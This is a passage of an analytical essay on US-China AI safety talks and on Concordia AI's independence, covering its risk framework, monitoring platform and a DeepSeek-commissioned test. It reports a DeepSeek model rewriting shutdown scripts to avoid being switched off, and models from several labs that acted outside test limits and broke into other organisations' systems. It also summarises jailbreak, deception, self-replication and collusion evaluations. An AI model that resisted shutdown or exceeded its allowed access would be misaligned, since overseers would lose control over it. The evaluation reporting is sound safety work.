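Talks can also let governments look responsible while they change nothing. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). IAPS also noted that some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a meeting.

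Supporters answer that results take time. Hass said that in seven years of the Brookings dialogue, some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then progress came in sudden steps. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch admitted that recent engagement between the two countries had produced little except frustration, but thought talks could prepare them for more serious coordination as the dangers grew. Their argument is plausible but hard to disprove, because a supporter can describe any fruitless year as preparation, so the official record is a better test.

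That record gives little support to the complaint about concessions, at least on the issue China has pressed hardest. American officials did not discuss export controls on AI chips at the May summit. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they kept the controls out of the September talks too. Washington tightened the controls shortly before the leaders met again in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But the two sides were negotiating over tariffs and farm goods at the same time, so Washington could have made a concession elsewhere.

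### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China sent mismatched delegations to the Geneva talks of 14 May 2024. The talks ended without a joint statement, a shared project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. Earlier contact between experts might have exposed the mismatch, but the Brookings dialogue had already been running for about five years and had not prevented it.

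That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credited this agreement to the Geneva talks and said the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

After the May 2026 summit, China announced that the two governments would start a new dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months after the summit. At the talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the meeting was part of a round of trade consultations. Days later, while Xi was visiting Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set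 up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Meanwhile, Trump was telling the public that no new guardrails were needed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy differed from its public position. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence again without defining it.

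The November meeting in Shenzhen went a little further. BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the round of dialogue due that month also took place. Two days before the leaders met, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

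### Did track 2 cause any of it?

The incident channel is the best candidate for a safety benefit from unofficial talks. Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, had spent years in those track 2 talks. On 12 May 2026 Xiao published an essay warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao proposed that the United States and China set up ways to communicate about AI incidents, and four months later the two governments agreed to do so.

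But the idea was already popular. Cai called for incident reporting in the same week as Xiao, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged it at the UN Security Council in September. Officials also had reason to want it, because over the summer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot had acted outside the limits of their tests, and some had broken into other organisations' systems. Washington also made the formal proposal, while Xiao was writing in Beijing. The dates are consistent with influence from track 2, but Bessent's team could easily have reached the same idea without it.

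The link is weaker for the weapons agreements. The Brookings dialogue had covered AI and national security for years before the Lima statement, but neither Hass nor Edelman claimed credit for the statement in the podcast. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested extending the Lima consensus to other nuclear powers and working out more detailed rules. The Shenzhen agreement instead widened the principle to military decisions in general.

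Concordia's role is even harder to establish. It visited OpenAI after the governments had agreed on the channel, so the visit cannot have contributed to that decision. Its newsletter brought Xiao's and Cai's proposals to English-speaking readers in May, but there is no evidence that Bessent's team used the newsletter.

Bessent previewed the Shenzhen meeting on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which organises the digital economy dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His speech there shows that track 2 organisers have access to senior officials, but not that those officials took their advice.

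Better evidence could come from details the governments have left open. They still have to decide how serious an incident must be before one country alerts the other, and how the other should respond. Experts could draft thresholds and test them in the joint exercises that Xiao proposed, using public incidents so that nobody has to reveal a secret. If the governments then adopted a threshold that first appeared in a joint track 2 text, it would be much easier to argue that the talks had made a difference.

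## Whether Concordia AI can be independent inside China's political system

Foreign readers learn much of what they know about Chinese AI safety from Concordia, which depends on the goodwill of the institutions it describes. It advises government bodies, sits on standards committees and has written a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Its staff may drop a subject before any official objects, because they might lose a committee seat or a co-author if they published a harsh report.

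People usually raise the worry about independence with Chinese organisations in general. Maxwell's account of Concordia's American trip, for example, quoted no critic of the group. Tse calls Concordia "an independent social enterprise". He also told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", which he thought might make their views on policy more coherent. A sceptic would expect the same closeness to discourage open disagreement.

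Outsiders cannot see which reports Concordia decided not to write. But Concordia has published a lot, and some of its subjects are much more awkward than others for the authorities or its clients.

### Money and the law

Foreign nonprofits can legally work in China in two ways, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Under the Overseas NGO Law, they can register a representative office, or they can file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. A nonprofit that does neither may not carry out or finance activities in the country. Chinese charities face a separate constraint, because the Charity Law has stated since a 2023 amendment that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

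Chinese donors gave social organisations and Red Cross bodies about 151 billion yuan in 2023, and roughly a tenth of it went to scientific research. The figures do not show how much reached AI safety. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". Corvino argued that the rules favour people inside established institutions, and that commercial safety groups need paying customers.

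Concordia takes consulting fees from companies, which makes it less dependent on donors but also means that some of the firms it reports on could become clients. DeepSeek, for instance, paid for the tests in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia's announcement named the client and described the terms, but not the fee. Readers would need to know how much of Concordia's income comes from Chinese companies, from public bodies and from foreign donors to judge how strong the pressure on it is.

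### Working with state-backed laboratories

The usual reply is that nobody can influence Chinese institutions without working with them. Very little AI safety research in China happens outside those institutions. EconoTimes reported that 20 of the 28 main research groups in Concordia's July 2026 survey were at universities, and that Shanghai AI Lab had co-written about one paper in ten. A group that avoided all these institutions would have few people to talk to and no say in the standards.

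Some evidence suggests that access gets results. Thorbecke cited an analysis which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. DeepSeek then let Concordia publish a test of its model, and Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks in its safety document. However, Concordia tested DeepSeek's model as a "black box", sending it questions and reading the answers without seeing how it worked inside. A foreign group with no Chinese connections could have run many of the same tests.

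Human rights groups raise a different objection, that joint research can strengthen a repressive state. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarised an investigation of two laboratories that had co-written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. One was the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from Shanghai AI Lab. The institute's director was a senior scientist at the company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Some of the joint papers covered tracking people through crowds or recognising them by their walk.

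The announcement named neither Concordia nor Shanghai AI Lab, and the objection applies to them only in part. A guide to when a developer should stop deploying a dangerous model does not give the police a tool, as a method for recognising people by their walk does. But working together can improve a state-backed laboratory's reputation abroad, whatever the paper is about. The foundation called for human rights checks and full disclosure of partnerships. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab disclosed their partnership by putting both names on the framework.

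### The risk management framework

That framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, guides companies that develop general-purpose models through six steps, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) listed as risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. A developer identifies the severe harms its model could cause, sets limits for each, tests the model against those limits and adds safeguards where the results require them. Governance covers who inside the company is responsible for this work.

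Each risk has two thresholds, which divide the results into three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a danger the developer should not accept.

| Test result | Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Below the yellow line | Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Between the two lines | Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and deploy only under controls |
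| Over the red line | Red | Suspend deployment, development or both |

Suppose a model gives a beginner some real help with making a dangerous pathogen, but not enough to succeed. The developer might place the model in the yellow zone and release it only with filters and checks on users. If a later version could guide the beginner through the whole process, it would cross the red line and the developer should stop.

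Concordia's technical staff contributed to the test results that came out with the framework. The researchers tested 18 models by Concordia's count at the launch, or more than 20 according to the podcast's notes, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
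- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), added harder cases. In one experiment, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on others. They also studied agents that go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, tested self-replication with limited computing resources, and tried several countermeasures.

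A rule to suspend development is stricter than anything the Chinese government requires of frontier developers, so Concordia was willing to go further than the law. But its proposal hardly defied the authorities. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab had already proposed yellow and red lines in 2024, as part of a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission praised Zhou's idea at the conference where the framework came out. The framework is also voluntary and relies on developers to suspend their own development if they cross a red line.

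### The monitoring platform

Concordia has more freedom on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, where it tests models without asking their developers. The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, covered the third quarter of 2025. It included models from 15 leading developers and dealt with cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

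Concordia gives each model a Capability Score for its dangerous abilities and a Safety Score for how well it avoids misusing them or helping others to. It also calculates a Risk Index and lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For instance, suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and model B scores 70 for each. B is not on the list, because A is more capable and less safe. A third model with 60 for capability and 40 for safety is on it, because neither A nor B is less safe. Most of the models Concordia listed were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about as safe.

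In the year to that report, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. A single high-risk model can raise these figures, so they are a poor guide to the average model. The loss-of-control result is also indirect, because Concordia used honesty as one warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model might hide its abilities or intentions. On an honesty test, 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100.

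Chinese models did worse than the best American ones. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models became riskier and then safer in the three areas other than loss of control, while the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok, an American model, also rose sharply. Concordia also tested the models against 31 kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 out of 100.

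The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap in September 2025. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agreement between CAISI and Concordia is reassuring because their interests are opposed. CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, and Concordia works in Beijing. But CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives far more often than American models did, and Concordia's platform did not include political content among its four areas.

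Concordia AI's later results have been no more reassuring. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform weeks earlier, so the August figures can be compared with those from 2025 only if the scoring stayed the same.

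### The test DeepSeek paid for

Independence is harder to maintain in a commissioned test, because the tester may want more work from the client. According to Concordia AI, DeepSeek had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests and could not change or veto the findings. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. These terms prevent the client from editing the report, but they don't remove the incentive to win another contract. Concordia AI's advisory work for AI companies also creates a conflict of interest, like that of an accounting firm that advises the companies it audits.

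The results were mixed for DeepSeek. Concordia compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 model with an earlier version and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. DeepSeek could fairly advertise the main finding, that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. For example, the model could help someone find and exploit a software flaw, but it could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target.

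Other findings were much less favourable. In tests without guardrails (the extra filters and controls that a company puts around a model), V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being switched off, and with guardrails it still did so in 12%. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. V4 Pro was also clearly worse than the other models at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics.

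Concordia warned readers to treat the shutdown figures with care, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. This might have made it behave better, or worse if it did not think the situation was real. But according to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients for a loss of human control were already present.

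The DeepSeek report is good evidence that Concordia will publish bad news about a paying client, but weaker evidence that it would upset the government. TC260's September framework had already warned about models that disable shutdown scripts, so this was an officially approved concern by November.

In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating models, but a place at the workshop does not certify that Concordia is independent.

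### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a more delicate subject. In September 2026, two months after President Xi called for wider access to open-source AI, Concordia published *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, an analysis of how China weighs the risks and benefits.

China has strong reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* pointed out that they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win the country goodwill. It concluded that officials had not seen releasing models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the policy also helps Chinese developers cope with a shortage of computing power.

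Even so, Concordia was not breaking a taboo by asking whether the releases were safe. Cheung and Wang had reported in August that Beijing was moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Companies were becoming more careful too. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

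Concordia's tests are a better sign of candour than the title of its article, because they quantify the problem. Its 2025 monitoring report had found open-weight models about as safe as closed ones, except on biological risks. The DeepSeek assessment showed why such a comparison can mislead. V4 Pro broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, which anyone who downloads the model can leave off. Guardrails raised its safety scores under jailbreak attempts by 18 to 47 points.

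Concordia's published tests of Chinese models also matter to American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Moonshot's Kimi. Maxwell reported in November that two Republican lawmakers had begun investigating American firms' use of Chinese AI. Such firms can learn from a published test which protections they would need to add, and because the models' weights are public, they can also check many of Concordia's results themselves.

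### What the surveys count

Concordia's yearly survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, is best known for its count of research papers. According to the 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers and preprints with substantial contributions from Chinese authors, but only if they studied large models or AI for scientific research, which left out safety work on smaller models. It sorted these papers into alignment (controlling what a model is inclined to do), robustness against attacks, monitoring for dangerous abilities, and wider risks such as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

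| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Roughly April to October 2023 | 6 on average |
| The six months before the May 2024 survey | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

These figures show slower growth than the podcast's "couple" of papers a month in 2023 suggested. The count has still risen nine- to tenfold from six, but part of that increase may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. The definition is also broad. It counts a paper on watermarking AI-generated text the same as one on whether a model would resist shutdown, so the total is a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers work on loss of control.

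Concordia sometimes reports less impressive numbers than it could. In 2024 it raised its standard for a "key" research group, and the total fell from 13 to 11. It also admitted that the prizes and citation rankings it used to judge the researchers were incomplete and out of date.

Its newsletters are also fairly frank about official policy. *AI Safety in China #23* said that the AI clause in a revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that a standard on AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. After the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI wrote that companies' accounts of how they were keeping their safety pledges were "relatively generic". Concordia AI can also be generous. *AI Safety in China #24* pointed out that a government white paper linked AI to chemical risks but not to nuclear, biological or cyber ones, and suggested that officials might simply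 have wanted to highlight China's role in a chemical safety workshop.

All this criticism is that the government does too little about AI safety. Criticizing how the government itself uses AI would be much more dangerous, and the 2024 survey was not designed to do that. The survey excluded lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. Its focus on accidents and misuse involving frontier models also left little room to discuss police surveillance. It mentioned content controls mainly to distinguish them from frontier safety, and it described a Shanghai AI Lab test for "Chinese values, such as harmony" without discussing what that might mean for political speech.

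Concordia reasonably explained that this scope followed the agenda of Britain's Bletchley summit. Groups with much more freedom have also avoided the subject. The study for the Human Rights Foundation found that only two of about 30 major AI ethics centres had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Centres at Oxford and Cambridge were among those that stayed silent, so Concordia's silence alone does not prove that Beijing is pressuring it. But the silence does mean that anyone studying Chinese censorship or surveillance needs other sources, such as China Media Project's tests of how Chinese models answer questions about Uyghur culture.
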